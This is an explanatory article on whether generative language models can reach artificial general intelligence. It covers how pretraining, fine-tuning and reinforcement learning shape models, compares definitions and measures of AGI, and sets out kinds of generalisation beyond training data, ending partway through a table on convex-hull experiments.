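# Artificial general intelligence and the limits of generative models outside their training data

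## Generative models and the argument that general intelligence is a further step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other data resembling its training data, usually by predicting the next piece of a sequence. ChatGPT and its competitors grew out of generative models of text, and popular accounts often present AGI as the next step. *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023) quotes IBM's description of generative AI as models that produce content "based on the data they were trained on". The definitions of AGI it compares, by contrast, all explicitly or implicitly describe a system that adapts to changes in its environment and solves new problems beyond those in its training data.

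The 2025 position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* tested the leading language models of the time on simple tasks, such as printing and sorting, in obscure programming languages with unfamiliar syntax. Language models solve these tasks easily in Python and Java, but they struggled to apply that understanding in the unfamiliar languages. The paper interprets this as a sign of the gap between "artificial useful intelligence" and general intelligence, and proposes training models differently from the start.

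The full argument has four premises about the training distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different examples appear in the data that developers use to train a model.

1. Training fits a generative model to the distribution of its training data.
2. Systems that developers fit in this way fail on tasks outside that distribution.
3. General human-level intelligence includes handling such tasks.
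4. General intelligence therefore needs something that generative models lack.

The last of these is the conclusion that people draw from the other three, and it follows only if "generative model" means the same thing throughout. Evidence about a bare text predictor does not automatically apply to a product like ChatGPT, which goes through several further kinds of training before anyone uses it.

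### How developers build a current system

Developers start with pretraining. They collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

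Training reduces a quantity called the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model sees "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.10, then "like" 0.40, then "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average, 2.07, is the loss on the sentence. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.50 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the loss would be 1.30. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 7.9 for the first model and 3.7 for the better one. A perplexity of 7.9 means that the model was about as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

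Companies rarely publish such figures for their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of the company's models on a fixed evaluation set in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% on the correct next token. The gains look small partly because much of any text is easy to predict, and the improvement comes on the hard tokens.

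Pretraining produces a base model, which the training manual *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as having "knowledge without behavior". A base model that receives a question may well continue with three more questions, because pages of questions usually go on that way. Developers correct this through instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same next-token training on examples of requests with good responses until the model answers in the right form. For example, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models tuned mainly for programming, lists roughly 60 billion tokens of mixed instruction data, then three rounds of fine-tuning of about 40 billion tokens each. Many developers also add preference tuning, which trains the model towards responses that people, or a smaller model that predicts people's preferences, score more highly.

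In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, the model writes many attempts at a problem without being given a written solution. A program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code against tests or comparing the final number with the known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model takes in information slowly this way. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pretraining provides a token's worth of information for each token, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict on an attempt thousands of tokens long provides at most one bit. Developers still made this method a main focus of scaling from 2024, mostly to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

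In practice, developers combine the methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model built from several expert models. Its developers fine-tuned a separate expert for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding, and trained each with reinforcement learning. They then had a single model write its own answers and trained it to bring its probabilities closer to those of all the experts.

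A finished model typically works inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. The harness passes the model's requests to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, adds the results to the text the model reads, and saves files for later. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a programming harness in which the model keeps notes when its context window (the text it can read at once) fills up, and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. The harness can also affect test scores. OpenAI used its own harness, which changed two settings, to run Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses novel interactive environments.

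Besides learning during training, a model can pick up a task from material in its prompt or session, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a capable model given ten sentences in an invented language, with their translations, can often translate an eleventh. What it learned this way is lost when the session ends, except for anything the harness saved to a file.

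By December 2026 the strongest public models could operate ordinary software, carry out long programming jobs and contribute to research mathematics. Astra, for example, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. But it was unreliable at some tasks, and scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of OpenAI's listed tests of professional work.

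The term "generative model" exactly describes a pretrained model, whose whole aim is to produce text with the statistics of its training text. The term still applies to the finished system, which generates one token after another, but it leaves out the purpose of most of the work done after pretraining. A coding assistant that faithfully imitated the code on the internet would reproduce bugs about as often as they occur there, whereas its developers want code that passes the tests.

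### How far fitting to data describes the result

For pretraining and instruction tuning, the first premise is true as a matter of algebra. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, set out the identity:

loss = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data

The entropy depends only on the dataset, so changing the model's weights does not affect it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it is zero only when the two match. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as moving the model towards the data distribution.

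The identity specifies the target of training but leaves open how the model behaves outside the training data. A model that matched a finite dataset perfectly would give any sentence outside it a probability of zero and so be useless, which is why developers test models on text held back from training. How a model handles a sentence it has not seen depends on its inductive bias, the kinds of rule it tends to infer when many fit the data, and the loss on the training data does not determine this.

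Reinforcement learning has a different target. Huang and colleagues show that with pass-or-fail rewards, the target of an ideal update is the model's own distribution of answers, restricted to those that pass. If a model solves a problem by one method in 6% of its attempts, by a second method in 2%, and gets it wrong in the other 92%, the target gives the two methods probabilities of 75% and 25%, and wrong answers zero. Both methods become 12.5 times as likely, regardless of how often they appear in human-written text. The new information comes from the checker, which tests something independent of the training corpus, such as whether a piece of code runs.

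Reinforcement learning still starts from the fitted model. A method that never appears among the attempts gets no reward and so is not reinforced, which is why *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". That slightly overstates the limit, because a language model gives almost every sequence some probability. "Never" here means "too rarely to appear in the sample", and a method that is rare in one round of training can become common after several. However, Huang and colleagues find that random noise in repeated updates tends to narrow the range of answers over a long run, so the rarer method in the example might instead disappear. Developers also differ in how they describe the effect of this training. Raschka writes that training after pretraining lets a model access knowledge it already has, while *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open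 models, describes it as "eliciting, refining and adding" capabilities. The evidence from mathematics bears on whether this adding really extends what a model can do.

It is easier to measure how much all this affects performance. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If two systems have equal loss but unequal ability, something else must account for the difference. Kaplan found such cases among OpenAI's models, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

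| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The index is a general measure of capability. Three models with nearly the same loss differ by 22 points on it, and GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss of the four, ranks third. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and interprets OpenAI's data as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (everything after pretraining)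 and the move to reasoning models. He also relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which would make the comparison with GPT-4 less reliable.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models whose weights anyone can download, reasoning models with equally good base models still improve over time at about half the pace of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

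None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Post-training also includes instruction tuning, which by the identity above is still fitting to data, though the data is better chosen. Longer reasoning when the system is used also raises scores. The comparisons show that the fit to the pretraining text does not by itself determine what a system can do, but they probably overstate how much of the remaining ability comes from something other than fitting.

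Pachocki himself credits pretraining more than the many other methods in modern AI, which he writes are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Evidence from 2026 gives this view some support. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The advances in mathematics came during this faster decline. Both sets of facts fit Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

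Systems have also moved further beyond plain fitting in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Where no such check exists, as with a judgement about a novel or a business plan, reinforcement learning has less feedback to use, and the finished system probably stays closer to the texts and human ratings that developers fitted it to.

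Tools and context both affect how closely a model's answers are tied to its training data. When a model uses a calculator for a long multiplication, the accuracy of the product does not depend on how often similar sums appeared in training, though the decision to use the calculator does come from training. In-context learning is harder to reconcile with the premise, because the ability itself comes from fitting the training data. Pretraining fits the probability of each next token given everything before it, which can include new text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the related point in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting the next word is a special task, because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. A model can therefore match its training data closely and still give answers that follow a rule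 found nowhere in that data.

The first premise is correct about base models and instruction tuning, but it is incomplete for the systems on sale in 2026. Reinforcement learning trains these systems using the results of checks, and tools and context supply material that was never in the training data. Many experiments on the second premise use small models trained only on prediction, so they test the argument as people usually state it. When a commercial system succeeds or fails, the result reflects the whole system, including the harness, so it is harder to tell which part was responsible.

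## What artificial general intelligence is taken to mean

The third premise of the argument is that general human-level intelligence includes handling tasks outside the training distribution. Whether that is true depends on the definition of AGI. Some definitions require this ability, while others would count a system that performs at a human level on most tasks only because its developers trained it on most tasks.

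### Origin of the term

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone noticed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his description of systems that rival the human brain, reason with general knowledge and can work in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase as a title for a book that the researcher Ben Goertzel and others were planning. The group had already considered "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence", according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. In about 2005 Gubrud pointed out his earlier use in one of the community's online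 discussions.

Goertzel's book, published in 2007, described AGI as AI with some self-understanding and self-control that can handle many kinds of complex problem and learn to handle problems that were unknown to it when it was built. The people who popularised the term therefore already had something like the third premise in mind.

The term AGI was partly a reaction against the AI research of its time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought the field had become too narrow, with projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, thought the term belittled everyone else's work. Mitchell adds that the goal later shrank. In 1970 the AI pioneer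 Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. When robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, common definitions dropped physical work, and AGI came to mean a machine that could do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Breadth and level

A definition of AGI has to specify both breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, and level, how well it does them, because a system with only one of these would not be called generally intelligent. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than any person, so its level is superhuman, but it can do almost nothing else. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, responded to remarks on any subject, mostly by picking out a keyword and turning the remark into a question, so it had breadth of a sort, but at a very low level.

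In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined generality and performance into a grid called Levels of AGI. It classifies systems as narrow or general, and rates their performance as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso or Superhuman. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, as "emerging AGI", meaning that they perform roughly as well as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

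The grid is clearer than most definitions, but Scientific American notes that it does not specify which tasks to test, how many a system must manage before it counts as general, or how to measure the human skill that systems are compared with. Two people using the same grid could therefore put the same system in different places.

### Economic value, efficient learning and typical human ability

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, breaks this into three conditions: the system must do a wide range of work, do it better than people and operate with a high degree of autonomy. It does not have to be conscious, have emotions or think as people do. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, restates the standard as an AI that employers would prefer to a person for almost any job. Writing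 about GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that predates Astra, Todd judged that AI clearly did not meet this standard.

The charter's definition concerns something people care about, but "most" could refer to hours, wages or the number of occupations. A system that did all office work and no physical work might pass by one count and fail by another. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also object that evaluators would have to test a system against a list of tasks that keeps growing. Economic value is a poor guide to generality. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, pointing out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

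François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from the practice. For a given level of skill, the idea is roughly:

intelligence = difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over the tasks in scope. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They have equal skill, but Chollet would count the first as far more intelligent, provided that its developers had not built in knowledge of card games. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the reasoning: benchmarks measure skill, and developers can buy skill with enough training data.

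Chollet's definition is demanding for generative models because the trillions of tokens used in pretraining lower the score, whether one classes them as prior knowledge or as experience. A model could do every job in the economy and still score poorly. That seems right for a measure of learning, but it is odd as a definition of AGI, since most people would call such a system generally intelligent. The exact quantities in the definition are also impossible to compute in general, so researchers rely on tests such as ARC-AGI, whose problems a system is unlikely to have practised.

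Legg now distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. It need not excel at anything, but a system that proves new theorems would not qualify if it could not do something that nearly everyone finds easy. Full AGI would cover everything that human minds can achieve, including the work of the greatest scientists and composers.

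### The Hendrycks score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult, and they provide a way to quantify it. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human ability tests. The psychologists mainly used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. In the theory, abilities form a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

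The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability's points among narrower ones, test the system on tasks like those psychologists give people, and add up the results. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One test of adaptation is a card-sorting task in which the test-taker learns only whether each card was in the right place and has to infer the sorting rule. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, got full marks on deduction, other people's beliefs and planning, half marks on induction and nothing on adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

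| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
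| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the only broad ability on which both models scored zero. Neither retained anything new from one session to the next. Users can partly compensate by putting a lot of material into the context window, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a workaround that becomes impractical over days or weeks. GPT-5 also scored zero on several narrower abilities, including visual reasoning, avoiding invented facts and seven of the ten speed tests.

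A low test score does not always reflect a lack of the ability the test is meant to measure. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The leading models did worse than most people when given the pictures. When given written descriptions of the same puzzles, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. Most of the difficulty was apparently in seeing the puzzles. A model can therefore fail an unfamiliar task for reasons that have little to do with its unfamiliarity.

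Khoja, a co-author of the score, put the chance of a company releasing a model that scores above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. They thought long-term memory needed a breakthrough, but perhaps only one comparable to the first reasoning models. If so, the fourth premise is at best half right, because current systems lack something that developers could add without abandoning the approach. *Continual Learning*, a commentary on the score, draws a nearly opposite conclusion from the zero for long-term memory. It argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while progress on lasting memory is undetectable.

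In August 2026 the official web page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja later wrote, in a note introducing his essay with Hiscott, that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he gave no new scores. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a good harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. The 57% figure therefore does not show how capable the models of late 2026 are, but the method is still a useful example of how to make a definition measurable.

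The framework also has limits that would affect any new scores. Its definition refers to a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% means mastering every ability tested, which is well beyond a typical graduate. The tests come as descriptions with examples, so different graders can reach different totals. Todd suspects that even 100% would fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

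Krakauer's paper is relevant to this last worry. In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the correlation between abilities. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. This correlation is partly why a short test is informative about a person. If a model's abilities were less closely correlated, passing the same test would reveal less about what else it can do.

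Krakauer looked for such a factor in the benchmark scores of language models. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The last group contained only four models, so the evidence for a decline is tentative. The 92% figure is partly due to later models being better at everything. Still, the result suggests some caution about applying human tests to machines, particularly as developers improve some skills much faster than others.

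### Adding up unequal abilities

The total Hendrycks score is an arithmetic mean, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth would score 90% overall, which sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

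The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One zero makes the product zero, so the same system scores 0%. If its weakest ability improved from 0% to 10%, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 90% to 91%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 79%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the choice of mean into an adjustable setting. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is:

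AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, so a system needs fairly even abilities to do well. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (Fourati's figure for the arithmetic mean) to 24%.

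The reason for the stricter measure is sound, since a system with no lasting memory cannot do many ordinary jobs even if it is very good at calculus. The exact numbers are less convincing. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the true geometric mean is zero because one of the ten scores is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. Replacing them with 1% would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the combined measure from 24% to about 36%. The result therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary choice, since no test of memory is precise enough to distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of 1%.

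Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, avoids the problem by not combining its results into a total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

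Evaluators would test a system on many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample, which is fairly close to the minimal AGI of Legg, a co-author of the paper. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that.

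Burnell and colleagues criticise both Chollet's and Hendrycks' tests for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own framework improves on the comparison with people, but it is still a plan. The paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems, and good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition do not yet exist. They also recommend evaluating the whole system, including its tools, because developers increasingly build these in. They acknowledge that the same model can then count as more intelligent if it is given a better harness.

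### Whether human intelligence is general

Most of these definitions use people as the standard of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake because human intelligence is specialised. Evolution equipped people for tasks that mattered to survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see. People think their own intelligence is general because they rarely notice the tasks they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

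The psychologist Alison Gopnik, writing in Scientific American, denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. For example, young children's minds change rapidly, which helps them learn quickly and flexibly but makes them poor long-term planners.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the argument about specialisation is based on a confusion between general intelligence and universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

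*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states the objection mathematically. Calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Generality is then the system's expected performance on tasks drawn from that distribution of tasks. If a system succeeds at 99% of office tasks and 20% of household tasks, its overall success rate is 91% when nine tasks in ten are office tasks, but 28% when nine in ten are household tasks. Majumdar also proves that a small change in the distribution can make a system that met the definition fail it.

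These arguments refute absolute claims of generality. No system does well at every possible task, because some tasks are uncomputable and a method that suits one kind of problem will suit others badly. But few definitions of AGI claim that much generality. Hendrycks and colleagues use human cognition because it is the only existing example of general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues call human capabilities "a key reference point". Neither approach requires people to be good at everything. A definition can use the range of things people do as a standard of breadth, just as horsepower uses the horse as a standard of power without implying that nothing could be more powerful than a horse.

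Majumdar objects to the human standard too, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, so "human-level" on its own does not specify a level. This criticism is fair, but the sampling plan of Burnell and colleagues partly addresses it by specifying which people take part, what they may use and how to compare the results. Choosing the tasks still takes judgement, and different choices could lead to a different verdict on the same system.

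Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Their definition resembles Chollet's but sets a higher standard, has a wider scope, and makes adaptation to unfamiliar tasks even more central. The objection that humans are not general therefore does little to weaken the third premise, since those who raise it want AI to be more adaptable.

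### Which definitions require unfamiliar tasks

The definitions differ considerably in how far they support the premise.

| Definition | Does it require performance on tasks unlike the training data? |
|---|---|
| Goertzel's book | Yes, explicitly |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if such tasks are a large enough part of paid work |
| Chollet | Yes, because the difficulty of generalisation is part of the measure |
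| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes for a score of 100%, but not for a score of 90% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes for learning; most other faculties need only unseen test questions |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Yes, if picking up something unfamiliar counts as typical |

OpenAI's charter gives the premise the least support. A model trained on good examples of every kind of paid work might outperform people at most of it without being able to handle anything new. It would start to fail as the work changed, for instance when a government rewrote the tax code or an employer adopted new software. How soon it failed would depend on how different the new work was and how often the model was retrained. In practice, the charter therefore requires some ability to handle novelty, but how much is an empirical question about jobs, and the word "most" allows a system to fail at the most unusual ones.

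The Hendrycks score tests the ability to handle novelty mainly through on-the-spot reasoning, defined as solving problems that learned habits alone cannot solve. A system without this ability could still score 90%. The tests may also fail to measure it, because a model that has practised thousands of similar puzzles may solve a supposedly novel one by habit. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones to detect contamination, meaning test material in the training data. Rephrasing exposes memorised answers, but it may not expose a model that has thoroughly learned a narrow type of puzzle.

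The private tests in DeepMind's framework have a similar limit. Keeping a question private ensures that the model has not seen it, but the question may still be of a familiar kind. For example, nobody may ever have written down the product of two particular ten-digit numbers, but multiplying them is a familiar kind of problem for a model trained on millions of multiplications. The framework's tests of the learning faculty go further, covering the acquisition of new concepts, skills and languages. Burnell and colleagues think that robust systems should also retain what they learn while in use.

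The premise is therefore reasonable for any definition that requires the full range of ordinary human abilities, because these include learning to do unfamiliar things, as people do when they start a new job or learn the rules of a game. But none of these definitions requires success at every task outside the training data, and people would fail that standard too. The premise is defensible if it means that an AGI handles unfamiliar tasks about as well as people do.

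The second premise therefore requires evidence that generative models do worse on unfamiliar tasks than people with comparable preparation. Evidence that the models get worse on such tasks is not enough, because people do too. The 2025 position paper found that language models struggled with simple programs in obscure programming languages. The relevant comparison is with programmers who knew Python and had the same instructions for the new language, because most well-educated adults could not have written the programs at all.

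Even that comparison is hard to make fairly, because a task can be familiar to a model but not to a person, or the reverse. A rare point of medieval law is new to almost everyone, but a model may have trained on several books about it. Judging whether a cup will fit on a crowded shelf is routine for a person but may be poorly represented in text. A model trained on far more text than anyone could read will be familiar with more written tasks than any individual. It could therefore match people across a very wide range of tasks while being much worse at learning something new to both.

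## What it means to go beyond the training data

The second premise of the argument is that generative models fail on tasks outside the distribution of their training data. People often shorten this to "models cannot extrapolate" or "networks only interpolate". These slogans cover several claims, because a test case can be new in several ways, and a model that fails on one kind of new case may do well on another.

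### Seven kinds of new case

Suppose a developer trains a small model on 100,000 written arithmetic problems. Each addition problem uses two whole numbers below 1,000, but neither number is between 400 and 599. Nine in ten of the addition problems are in English and the rest are in French. The subtraction problems are all in English, and none has a negative answer.

| Kind of test case | What makes it new | Example |
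|---|---|---|
| New example from the same distribution | It could have been in the training data but happened not to be | 217 + 348, in English |
| Shift in frequencies within the same support | Every case could have appeared, but the proportions differ | A test in which nine additions in ten are in French |
| Case outside the support | It had no chance of appearing | 450 + 520 |
| Case outside the convex hull | It is not a weighted average of training examples | 1,200 + 1,500 |
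| New combination of known parts | Each part appeared, but never together | A subtraction in French |
| Longer case | It has more parts or steps than any training example | A sum of five numbers |
| New concept | It needs an idea that no training example uses | 3 − 5, which needs negative numbers |

Developers measure the first kind whenever they test a model on text held back from training. The next two depend on the support, which is the set of cases that have any chance of appearing in the data. The support is a property of the process that produced the data, so a case can be in the support but missing from the sample, as 217 + 348 is here. For the same reason, the support is hard to determine from a sample. If a type of problem has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each time, a sample of a million problems has a 37% chance of containing none of that type.

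Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call success on the second kind "density generalization" and success on the third "support generalization". They define the training and test distributions as having the same support in density generalization and no overlap in support generalization. They applied these definitions to short arithmetic programs, representing each program as a point with 32 coordinates. For the support test, they trained models on programs from the 80% of points nearest the centre and tested them on programs from the outer 20%.

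The seven kinds overlap. The French subtraction, the sum of five numbers and 3 − 5 all had no chance of appearing in the training data, so they are also outside the support. But 450 + 520 is outside the support and inside the convex hull, because both numbers lie between others that the model trained on. Some cases are hard to classify. One could describe 3 − 5 as a new combination of familiar parts, since the training data includes both digits and the minus sign, or as a new concept, since the data includes no number below zero. Anyone who claims that models cannot handle new concepts therefore has to specify what counts as a part.

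### The convex hull in many dimensions

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For points on a line, it is the stretch from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. It seems natural to call a prediction inside this region interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and in one or two dimensions this matches what most people mean by those terms.

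In high dimensions, however, almost every new point is outside the convex hull of the training data. A point inside the hull cannot be more extreme than all the training examples in any direction, and this becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a dataset has 999 examples, each with 1,000 independent features. A new example has a 99.8% chance of falling within the observed range on any one feature, but only a 14% chance of doing so on all 1,000. Even then it may be outside the hull, which also depends on how the features combine.

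*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large and there are fewer than about 2^(d/2) ÷ d points, a new point is almost certain to fall outside their convex hull. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each, so the threshold is a 116-digit number, while the training set has about 50,000 images.

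Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured the percentage of test images that fall inside the hull of the training images. In one experiment, they used a trained image-recognition network to convert each image into 512 numbers, then picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and calculated the percentage using only those.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
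|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
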